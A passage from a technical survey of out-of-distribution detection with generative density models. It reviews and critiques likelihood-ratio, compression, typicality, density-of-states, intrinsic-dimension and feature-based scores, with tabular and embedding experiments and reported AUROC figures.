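Most attempts to fix the inversion change the score and keep the fitted density. A corrected score combines the log-likelihood with another quantity, such as a second model's log-likelihood or the size of the compressed image. Each correction adds an assumption about OOD inputs and tends to fail where that assumption is wrong. Researchers now use the corrections from 2019 and 2020 mainly as baselines for newer methods.

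### Likelihood ratios

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) started from the problem of identifying bacteria by their DNA. A classifier built for this will receive sequences from species that were undiscovered when it was trained. The researchers fitted an autoregressive model to sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihood hardly separated them from new ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, so an unfamiliar species can score highly just because of its GC-content.

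Their remedy treats each input as a background part and a semantic part, generated independently. A second model q₀ learns only the background, and the score is

LLR(x) = log q(x) − log q₀(x),

with low values counting as OOD. To train q₀, the researchers replaced a random share of the letters or pixel values in the training data, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys specific patterns but keeps the overall statistics. If both models rate the background equally well, it cancels.

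Suppose a picture of clothing has 400 background pixels and 384 clothing pixels, while a digit has 650 background pixels and 134 stroke pixels. Both models give each background pixel a log-probability of −0.05. The main model gives −3 to each clothing pixel and −5 to each stroke pixel, and q₀ gives −4 to both. The main model then assigns the digit a higher log-likelihood than the clothing, −703 against −1,172, because the digit has more background pixels. The log-likelihood ratio between the main model and q₀ correctly ranks the clothing higher, at +384 against −134 for the digit.

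The score uses q₀ in place of the unknown p_ood in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so it is optimal if OOD inputs look like randomly altered familiar ones. Ren and colleagues report that the ratio did much better than plain likelihood on images and better than existing methods on DNA. However, they chose the rate of alteration using OOD examples from another source, such as images of letters when the final test used digits. They also describe tuning the rate on simulated OOD data.

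*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a test of the ratio with Glow and a fixed rate of 15%. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting the reference barely changed the ranking, and the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of plain likelihood's on every OOD set, including house numbers, where the ratio scored 0.064. The researchers suggest that the method may suit autoregressive models better because their likelihood splits naturally into one term per pixel.

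Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, used a second flow trained on general images as the reference. Such a model is more likely to describe familiar and OOD photographs about equally well, which is Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's condition for the entropy terms to cancel. The method also assumes that OOD inputs resemble the general collection. For an image unlike anything in either training set, the score is the difference between two unreliable numbers. The developer also needs a suitable collection, which may not exist outside photography.

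### Subtracting compressed size

A file compressor can replace the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, first showed that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The log-likelihood rose at each step. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. A compressor alone would have detected OOD images with about the same accuracy as the density models.

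Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ q(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. High values count as OOD. For example, the average house number takes 2.39 bits per dimension under Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and the average new photograph takes 3.46. If a compressor needed 2.2 and 3.9 bits, the scores would be 0.19 for the house number and −0.44 for the photograph, which reverses the wrong ranking.

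Serrà and colleagues' score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that encodes x in L(x) bits implies a probability of 2^(−L(x)) for x. This implied outlier distribution gives more probability to images that compress easily, whereas Bishop's threshold assumes that all possible images are equally likely outliers.

On house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and to 0.929 with PixelCNN++. The correction helped far less with photographs of new objects. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.736 for Glow and 0.535 for PixelCNN++. Even these scores may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the in-distribution inputs. Glow's AUROC was 0.618 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, which should be indistinguishable from the training images. Some of the 0.736 therefore reflects the difference between training images and new ones.

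Bomatter and colleagues found worse failures with a flow-matching model trained on celebrity faces. The correction, which used PNG to measure compressed size, lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 for house numbers. Compared with PNG, the flow saved more bits on house numbers than on faces, so the correction made house numbers look even more normal. The choice of compressor is part of the assumption about OOD inputs, and data such as sensor readings may have no obvious compressor.

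### Typicality tests on batches and single inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea of a typical set into a test for a batch of M inputs. Its statistic is

|(1/M) · (−log q(x₁) − … − log q(x_M)) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ estimates the model's entropy by the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches from held-out familiar data, computed the statistic for each, and chose a value that only 1% of the batches exceeded.

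Batches help because averaging removes much of the variation between individual inputs. Suppose log-likelihoods are normally distributed and the average for OOD inputs differs from the average for familiar inputs by half a standard deviation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would detect about 2% of single OOD inputs, 47% of batches of 25, and 99% of batches of 100.

The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged in some of the researchers' experiments with Glow.

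| Familiar data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test can detect OOD inputs only if their average log-likelihood differs from that of the training data, whatever the batch size. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of the letter batches at every batch size in the table. With Glow trained on faces, the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images.

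A batch test also requires every input in the batch to come from the same source. One OOD image in a batch of 25 shifts the average only 1/25 as much as 25 OOD images would, and an unusually high likelihood can cancel an unusually low one. An operator who must accept or reject requests one at a time cannot use the test in this form.

With M = 1, the statistic becomes a score for a single input. The AUROC for detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-10 model was 0.870 in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and 0.790 in Bomatter and colleagues' experiments. However, the score also rates simple familiar images as unusual. In a pool of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, Bomatter and colleagues' typicality score ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most unusual.

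### Density-of-states estimation

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the code's log-density and a volume term, so two abnormal values can add up to a normal total. For example, a code term 1,000 nats too low and a volume term 1,000 nats too high leave the likelihood unchanged. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes examining such quantities separately:

1. Compute several statistics for each training image. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood, the code term and the volume term.
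2. Fit a one-dimensional density to each statistic by placing a small bump at every training value.
3. Score a new image by adding the log-densities of its statistics, and flag low totals.

Adding the log-densities treats the statistics as independent, although the first is the sum of the other two. A second version avoids this assumption by using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together. Both versions work on single inputs and rely on an OOD input having an unusual value of at least one chosen statistic or, in the second version, an unusual combination of values.

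For Glow trained on faces and tested against CIFAR-10, the single-input typicality score had an AUROC of 0.634, while the two density-of-states versions reached 0.861 and 0.949. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the density-of-states versions reached 0.973 and 0.955 on house numbers, but only about 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.50 and 0.53 on mirrored or upside-down CIFAR-10 images.

The success on mirrored celebrity faces is also hard to interpret. The AUROC was 0.945 in the first version and 0.985 in the second, although a mirrored face looks as normal as the original. The statistics may reflect traces of image processing that people do not notice.

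### Recent comparisons

Three recent papers retest the early corrections. Each cell in the table gives two AUROC figures. The first is for a model trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD images, which is the hard case for plain likelihood. The second is for the reverse, which is the easy case.

| Score | Kamkari and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues | Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
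| Plain likelihood | 0.063, 0.987 | 0.105, 0.980 | 0.026, 0.997 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299, 0.302 | not tested | 0.851, 0.964 |
| Compressed size | 0.835, 0.771 | 0.782, 0.729 | 0.794, 0.991 |
| Typicality, single input | not tested | 0.790, 0.954 | 0.887, 0.994 |
| Density of states | not tested | 0.802, 0.984 | not tested |

Every correction improves the hard case, but most make the easy case worse. Kamkari and colleagues think these methods had in effect been overfitted to the well-known failures, because earlier comparisons often left out the easy pairs. For example, when Kim and Yoon trained a flow on handwritten digits and tested it on clothing, the AUROC was 0.979 for plain likelihood, 0.341 for the compressed-size score and 0.087 for the likelihood ratio.

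The results also depend on the flow and the image processing. The first density-of-states version had an AUROC of 0.976 for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces in the original paper, but 0.432 in Bomatter and colleagues' test. The AUROC of plain likelihood also fell, from 0.914 to 0.496, so the correction alone cannot explain the difference.

In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a corrected score should never do worse than the log-likelihood it replaces. They require the gap between the corrected score's averages on familiar and OOD inputs to be at least as large as the log-likelihood's gap. This criterion is easy to satisfy artificially, since doubling any score doubles a positive gap without changing how the inputs are ranked. AUROC is a better test of the same principle because it depends only on the ranking.

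Li and colleagues' own method starts with the likelihood bound of a variational autoencoder. Part of the bound compares an image's code with a standard Gaussian, which also covers the codes of many OOD images. After training, they replace that Gaussian with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, then add a correction based on a compressor. They report that the combination matches or beats likelihood on a wide range of tasks.

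### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to identify thin regions with high density but little mass, such as the rod in their example of a rod and a disc. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a point roughly doubles the length of rod inside it but quadruples the area of disc. In general, the mass inside the ball grows in proportion to the radius raised to the power of the local dimension.

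The dimension has to come from the model itself. Counting neighbouring examples would not work for an OOD input, because the training set contains none nearby and the model never generates any. For a flow, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each pixel value changes when each code value changes slightly.
2. Find its singular values, which give the amount of stretching in each direction. A value near zero means that the image hardly varies in that direction.
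3. Count the singular values above a cut-off τ.

For a diffusion model, the researchers add a little noise to the image many times and compute the direction the model would move each copy. These directions point back towards the thin structure, at right angles to it. Near a flat disc in three dimensions, they all lie along one line, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. Near a rod, they span two dimensions, so the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1.

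No single τ worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues chose it using training images, without OOD examples. They counted the directions in which each image's nearest neighbours varied, then set τ so that the model's estimates agreed with those counts.

The monitor then flags an input if its log-likelihood is below a first threshold. If the log-likelihood is high enough, the monitor still flags the input if its estimated dimension is below a second threshold.

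The rule raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, and for detecting digits from 0.073 to 0.951 with a flow trained on clothing. When house numbers were the familiar data, it kept plain likelihood's scores of 0.987 and 0.996.

The researchers calculated these figures in a way that favours the method. At each false-alarm rate, they took the pair of thresholds that caught the most OOD inputs. Setting the dimension threshold to zero gives plain likelihood, so a figure calculated this way can never be lower than likelihood's own. An engineer without OOD examples could not identify the best pair. They would have to decide in advance how many false alarms to allow from each threshold, and a poor split would catch fewer OOD inputs.

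The added assumption is that OOD inputs with high likelihood vary in fewer directions than familiar ones. This is plausible for house numbers but much less so for celebrity faces, where the AUROC under a CIFAR-10 model was only 0.655. A normalised autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for OOD detection, scored 0.887 on the same pair. It did slightly worse on house numbers, with 0.919, and generates poorer images.

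The amount of computation is another limit. For a small colour image, the Jacobian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching networks, although it is manageable for Glow.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Adding noise to house numbers had made Glow rank them correctly, but a monitor cannot know in advance which inputs are OOD. Kim and Yoon use a second network to decide how much noise each input should get. The network is ResNet-152, an image classifier whose developers trained it on ImageNet. It turns each training image into a list of features, which the monitor stores. For a new image, the monitor finds the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored ones, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

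(1 − λ)α,

where α sets the overall strength. The flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image is the final score. With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04 and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets noise of 0.16. Less familiar images become noisier, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood.

Kim and Yoon also tried a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise, using λ to set the noise level. The table shows the AUROC for four of their ten pairs.

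| Familiar data | OOD data | Plain likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity λ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The noise-only version performs about as well as the full method, even though the flow never receives the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that a flow's ranking depends mainly on entropy and much less on image content. The information about content must come from λ. λ used alone as a score, without a flow, matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon do not claim to improve on λ.

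Pure noise is enough because the noise level determines λ, and a flow that gives stronger noise a lower likelihood can recover that level almost exactly. With α = 0.1, the setting for the noise-only version, similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give noise levels of 0.01 and 0.04. Over 3,072 values, the entropies of the two kinds of noise differ by 3,072 × log 4, or about 4,259 nats, while the log-density of each kind, under its own distribution, varies by only about 39 nats from sample to sample.

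To check whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from OOD inputs only moderately well. On three pairs with house numbers as the familiar data, the random numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.76. Using them to set the noise raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did contribute. But plain likelihood scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs without noise, so the test does not show that the flow would help on the hard pairs, where its ranking is wrong.

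The method assumes that the feature network distinguishes OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. If it does, a developer could use the similarity and leave out the density model. On corrupted digits, similarity alone did better than the full method for geometric changes such as rotation, which hardly affect entropy. The full method did as well or better when the corruption changed the entropy substantially.

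### Testing the codes of a flow model

Bomatter and colleagues test the code instead of the likelihood. A well-trained flow turns a familiar image into a code that looks like standard Gaussian noise. The code of a small colour image has 3,072 values, which is enough for a statistical test on a single image, without a batch.

The first test asks whether the values follow a standard normal distribution. After sorting them from z₁ to z_D, it computes the Anderson–Darling statistic,

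−D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [log Φ(zᵢ) + log(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. A large result means that the values have the wrong average, spread or shape.

The second test looks for patterns in the order of the values. It computes the code's power spectrum, which measures how strongly the values repeat at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The ratio is close to 1 for independent noise and higher when some frequencies dominate.

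The monitor combines the tests by ranking each result among held-out familiar images and taking the higher rank. The engineer sets a threshold on that higher rank, because setting one for each test separately would produce too many false alarms. If the tests were independent, two 5% thresholds would together flag 9.75% of familiar images.

These tests can catch codes that pass a typicality test, such as the one with a single value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else. Another example is a typical code with its values sorted from lowest to highest, because sorting creates an obvious pattern without changing the density.

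| Familiar data | OOD data | Plain likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, the code tests had an average AUROC of 0.85. Density of states averaged 0.78, typicality 0.69 and plain likelihood 0.59. The code tests were weakest on altered contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64), though the other three scores did no better than chance on fog.

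The method assumes that an OOD image leaves visible structure in its code, but some familiar images do too. The flow could not turn large areas of constant colour into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so a familiar object on a plain background can trigger a false alarm. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. The same weakness would probably help the monitor catch the blank camera frames that plain likelihood misses.

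Even a perfect flow does not guarantee detection. If a camera froze on one ordinary photograph, the flow would map every copy to the same ordinary code, and each copy would pass when tested alone. Only a test that compares several inputs could detect the repetition.

### A batch test for probabilistic circuits

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) propose such a test in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for a different kind of density model, the probabilistic circuit. The circuit's input nodes give the probabilities of single variables, its product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and its sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative distributions. The last node gives the likelihood of the whole input, while earlier nodes give the probabilities of smaller groups of variables.

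The researchers collect the probabilities from many nodes into a vector L(x). For a batch of T inputs, the statistic is the distance between the batch's average vector and the average that the circuit predicts:

‖(L(x₁) + … + L(x_T))/T − E_q[L(x)]‖.

The prediction can be computed exactly from the circuit, along with an approximate threshold, so the test needs no held-out data. The test currently works only for discrete variables. It also assumes that OOD inputs change the average probability at some node, so it cannot separate two distributions that have the same average at every node.

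The table gives average results on five tabular datasets, where the researchers treated one class as familiar and each of the others as OOD. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | OOD batches flagged | Familiar batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18% |

The test is no better than guessing on a single input, and on large batches it begins to flag familiar data because of the circuit's own errors. Any difference between the circuit's predicted average and the true average of familiar data stays the same as the batch grows, but the threshold for a batch of T inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Once the threshold is smaller than that difference, the test wrongly flags most familiar batches. On full-size binary images of digits, the false-alarm rate reached 82% for batches of 1,000.

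Calibrating on held-out familiar data, as Nalisnick and colleagues do, would reduce the false alarms but miss small shifts. For single inputs, Bhumika K and colleagues point to another recent method, Membership Circuits, which converts the result at each node into a p-value and combines these into one score.

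## Experiments on tabular data and learned features

Photographs are hard for density models to handle because each one has thousands of closely related pixel values. Most tables of data, such as medical measurements or payment records, have far fewer values per row, and plain likelihood detects unusual rows well. Likelihood also works better on features that a pretrained network extracts from images than on the pixels themselves, but the network can discard the differences needed to detect unusual inputs.

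### Plain likelihood on 47 tables

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), Kim, Phee and Yoon compared flow likelihood with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained each detector on half of each dataset's normal rows and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. The flow was NICE, an early design whose volume term is the same for every input. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over all the datasets, of the flow and the five detectors with the closest scores.

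| Detector | AUROC | AUC-PR | Average rank out of 14 | Share of datasets ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.8575 | 0.6398 | 3.7 | 6% |
| DRL (neural) | 0.8363 | 0.6124 | 5.0 | 9% |
| ICL (neural) | 0.8208 | 0.6170 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 0.5606 | 6.1 | 26% |
| NeuTraLAD (neural) | 0.8081 | 0.5694 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 0.8014 | 0.5060 | 6.2 | 21% |

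The flow's lead is modest, and tuning may account for some of it. Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same 47 datasets, which an engineer without labelled anomalies could not do. They tried 27 combinations of settings for the flow but five for the local outlier factor. When they picked the best settings for each dataset separately, the flow's lead over DRL fell from 0.021 to 0.010.

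The flow showed no severe inversions, which is more striking than its lead. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.4652, and between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. By contrast, flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of about 0.06 when tested against images of house numbers. Kim and colleagues trained their flow, NICE, by maximum likelihood, the same forward-KL objective used for the CIFAR-10 flows, so the objective alone cannot explain the inversions.

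RealNVP, a more flexible flow, did worse, with an average AUROC of 0.8480. A typicality test also did worse, scoring 0.8184, probably because few anomalies in these tables have unusually high likelihoods. The flow was fairly robust to anomalies in its training data. Raising their number from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows lowered the AUROC by two to four percentage points on the three datasets tested.

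### A relative definition of failure

A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset's anomalies are hard for any detector to find. Kim and colleagues therefore say that a density model shows the "counterintuitive phenomenon" only if it meets two conditions:

- More than a share β of the rival detectors have a higher AUROC than the density model.
- The smallest lead among those better rivals is greater than γ.

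Glow trained on CIFAR-10 meets both conditions on house numbers, where other detectors exceeded 0.9. The flow on the yeast data does not meet both. Seven of the 13 other detectors beat it, one by only 0.0002, and eight also scored below 0.5. An operator using the flow would still do worse than guessing. The best of the other detectors reached 0.6315, so the data do contain some usable signal.

The condition on the smallest lead is very lenient, because a single weak rival can keep a flow from counting as a failure. Suppose a flow had an AUROC of 0.10, twelve rivals had 0.95 and the last had 0.11. The smallest lead would be 0.01, so the flow would pass for any γ above 0.01. The researchers mainly tried values of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, but no rival beat the flow by more than 0.1663 on any dataset, so no dataset could have counted as a failure at those values. The AUROC figures themselves are better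 evidence that inversions are rare in these tables.

An engineer still has to check whether low or high likelihood indicates the inputs a monitor should catch. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that uses likelihood to detect queries meant to copy an energy system's intrusion detector. Low likelihood did indicate such queries, but according to the paper, the direction needs to be calibrated for each model and dataset. Calibration requires some examples of what the monitor should catch, and the developers used synthetic attacks.

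### Fewer dimensions

Kim and colleagues' first explanation for the difference from images is that tables have fewer dimensions. They start from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula for the gap between the average log-likelihoods of familiar and OOD inputs. Suppose the model is perfect, the columns of the familiar data are independent, and every column has the same density, p₁ for familiar inputs and r₁ for OOD inputs. With d columns, the gap is

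d · [KL(r₁||p₁) + H(r₁) − H(p₁)].

If the bracket is negative, OOD inputs have higher log-likelihoods on average than familiar ones, and each extra column widens the gap. Random variation in the log-likelihoods typically grows only in proportion to √d, so the AUROC falls towards zero. In the earlier example, with familiar inputs from N(0, I) and OOD inputs from N(0, I/4), the bracket is −0.375. The AUROC is 0.20 in two dimensions, 0.02 in ten and practically zero in 3,072.

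In the same example, the AUROC is below 0.5 in any number of dimensions, so having few columns makes an inversion milder but does not reverse it. Low dimension alone therefore cannot explain why the flow scored above 0.5 on 46 of the 47 datasets. Most of the anomalies must also lie where the density of normal rows is low.

Experiments on images are consistent with this interpretation. Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis to split images into components that are as independent as possible, then trained RealNVP on different numbers of components. The table gives the AUROC with likelihood alone as the detection score.

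| Familiar data | OOD data | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, the inversions became milder and the correct ranking became weaker, but none of them changed direction.

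The evidence from tabular data is weaker. On InternetAds, which has 1,555 columns, the most in the benchmark, the flow's AUROC was 0.875 with the original columns. It fell to 0.818 when the researchers compressed the data to 500 components, and rose only to 0.858 when they reduced these to 450.

High dimension can also expose faults in a flow's design. One synthetic test used two Gaussians that differed only in their means. A perfect model would have given inputs from the training distribution the higher average likelihood, but the trained flows' AUROC fell towards 0.5 in thousands of dimensions. Changing the network's activation function prevented the drop, so the researchers do not attribute it to dimension alone.

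### Weaker correlation between columns

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas a patient's age and blood pressure are only loosely related. Kim and colleagues measure this difference by estimating the intrinsic dimension of a whole dataset and dividing it by the number of recorded values, which gives a lower ratio when the values are strongly correlated. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for four of the tabular datasets. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows give high likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

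It is harder to show that the ratio explains results within the tabular data. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. Kim and colleagues give no such figure for the 19 datasets on which the flow ranked first or second, so low ratios may be just as common there. They acknowledge that the datasets differ in subject, type of anomaly and difficulty, any of which could contribute to the results. They do not extend their conclusion to genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns.

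### Image and text embeddings

An embedding is the list of features that an encoder network extracts from an input. Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on ten sets of image and text embeddings from *ADBench*, this time comparing it with six neural detectors.

| Dataset | Flow likelihood, AUROC | Best neural rival, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9527 | 0.9405 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9455 | 0.9380 |
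| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 0.9100 | 0.8874 |
| MNIST-C (corrupted digits) | 0.8950 | 0.8836 |
| SVHN | 0.5842 | 0.5774 |
| agnews (news) | 0.7591 | 0.7252 |
| yelp (reviews) | 0.6971 | 0.6750 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 0.6547 | 0.6087 |
| amazon (reviews) | 0.6194 | 0.6049 |
| imdb (film reviews) | 0.5013 | 0.5398 |

The flow ranked first on nine of the ten datasets, but that is little evidence that it would make a useful monitor. Its average AUROC was 0.86 on images and only 0.65 on text. It performed at chance on imdb and only slightly better on SVHN. Each dataset supplies both the normal inputs and the anomalies, so the SVHN figure measures how well the flow separates some house-number images from others, not how well it separates them from CIFAR-10 photographs.

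The researchers attribute the lack of inversions on embeddings to weaker correlation between features. They estimate an intrinsic dimension of 23 for the CIFAR-10 embeddings and 18 for SVHN, out of 512 features. These ratios of intrinsic dimension to feature count, 0.045 and 0.035, are higher than for pixels but far below those of the four tables. They are too similar to explain why the flow did so much better on CIFAR-10. All seven detectors performed close to chance on SVHN and imdb, which suggests that the embeddings contained little information about the anomalies.

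### Choosing the encoder

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested how much the encoder matters. They used ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes as the familiar data and passed them through a fixed encoder. They then trained a diffusion model on the features and used its likelihood as the score. The table gives the average AUROC over four sets of OOD images for this score and for a simpler one, the distance from an image's features to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

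| Encoder | Encoder trained with labels | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| DeiT | Yes | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| RepVGG | Yes | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT | Yes | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Changing the encoder moved the diffusion model's AUROC by up to 0.31, while changing the score moved it by at most 0.07. The diffusion model beat nearest neighbours on only two of the nine encoders, and on DINOv2 the difference was negligible. With MAE features, its AUROC on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, was 0.414, so inversions can occur in feature space too. The comparison slightly favours nearest neighbours, because the researchers chose the best number of neighbours from ten options.

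ViT gave the best results, and class labels improved them further. A diffusion model that also used the classifier's predicted class reached 0.964. Once the features were suitable, a much simpler density model did almost as well. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the mean of a fitted Gaussian, scaled by its covariance, reached 0.960.

The encoder's training data may explain some of these results. The ViT encoder had learned from ImageNet-21K, a far larger collection than the 1,000 familiar classes, so it may already have learned useful features for the supposedly unfamiliar images. Relevant training also helped in a medical experiment, in which Ding and colleagues treated tissue images without tumours as familiar and those with tumours as OOD. Diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with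 DINO, which had learned from everyday photographs.

Järve and colleagues had similarly uneven results with features from ResNet-18, a small image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, their diffusion model detected even house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. On ImageNet-200, it did worse than a single Gaussian. Its AUROC was 0.522 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.638 for less similar ones, compared with 0.709 and 0.772 for the Gaussian.

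It is unclear how accurate the density needs to be. For DINOv2 features, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models with higher likelihoods on held-out familiar images also detected OOD images better. But *MATCH* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in objects seen from several angles, reports that a RealNVP-based flow detected anomalies better than some other methods despite giving image features a much lower likelihood than the paper's flow-matching model did. The RealNVP-based flow needed 160.5 bits per dimension to describe the features, compared with 1.83 for the flow-matching model.

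### What an encoder can lose

Most encoders can lose information, unlike the invertible changes of coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh considered. If an encoder h gives two inputs the same features, h(x₁) = h(x₂), then every density fitted to those features gives both inputs the same score.

Suppose each familiar input consists of two independent measurements drawn from N(0, 1), and OOD inputs differ only in the second measurement, which has a mean of 10. A density over both measurements separates the two groups almost perfectly. If an encoder keeps only the first measurement, the groups have identical feature distributions, and every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 0.5. Neither forward nor reverse KL fitting can help, because the encoder has already removed the difference.

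More generally, if p_h and r_h are the distributions of familiar and OOD features, then

KL(r_h||p_h) ≤ KL(r||p).

Encoding can reduce the difference between the groups but never increase it, so the best possible monitor on features cannot outperform the best one on the original inputs. Features help in practice because real density models of pixels are far from optimal, and a good encoder discards much of the pixel-level regularity that gives house numbers their high likelihood.

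*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which some OOD inputs receive the same features, and therefore the same density, as familiar ones. In its experiment, the densities of OOD and familiar inputs overlapped in an ordinary feature space but not in one regularised to prevent collapse. The lack of overlap rules out collapse, but overlap alone would not prove it, since different features can have equal density. Järve and colleagues note that several feature-density methods use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the encoder can stretch its input. Better detection with these methods may therefore come from better features rather than a more accurate density.

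Ordinary classifier training encourages this kind of loss. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class move towards a single point. With C classes, these points span only C − 1 dimensions, so a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks has just one. Antlers and fur do not help separate the two classes, so training does little to make the features represent them, and the features of a deer could be close to those of trucks. The paper reports that the loss of dimensions is particularly severe when all the training images come from one domain.

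Calibrating the monitor on held-out familiar inputs cannot reveal the problem, because their features look normal. An engineer would need to test the encoder on examples of what the monitor should catch, such as deer, blurred images and badly scaled pixel values.

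## Trials of density monitors in systems meant for deployment

Researchers have tried density monitors on language models, brain recordings, aircraft landing systems and robots. They measured the monitors' errors on benchmarks, in simulation and in laboratory runs, not in live operation. The trials tested density monitoring in general, and none compared forward with reverse KL fitting.

### The MOOD benchmark for language models

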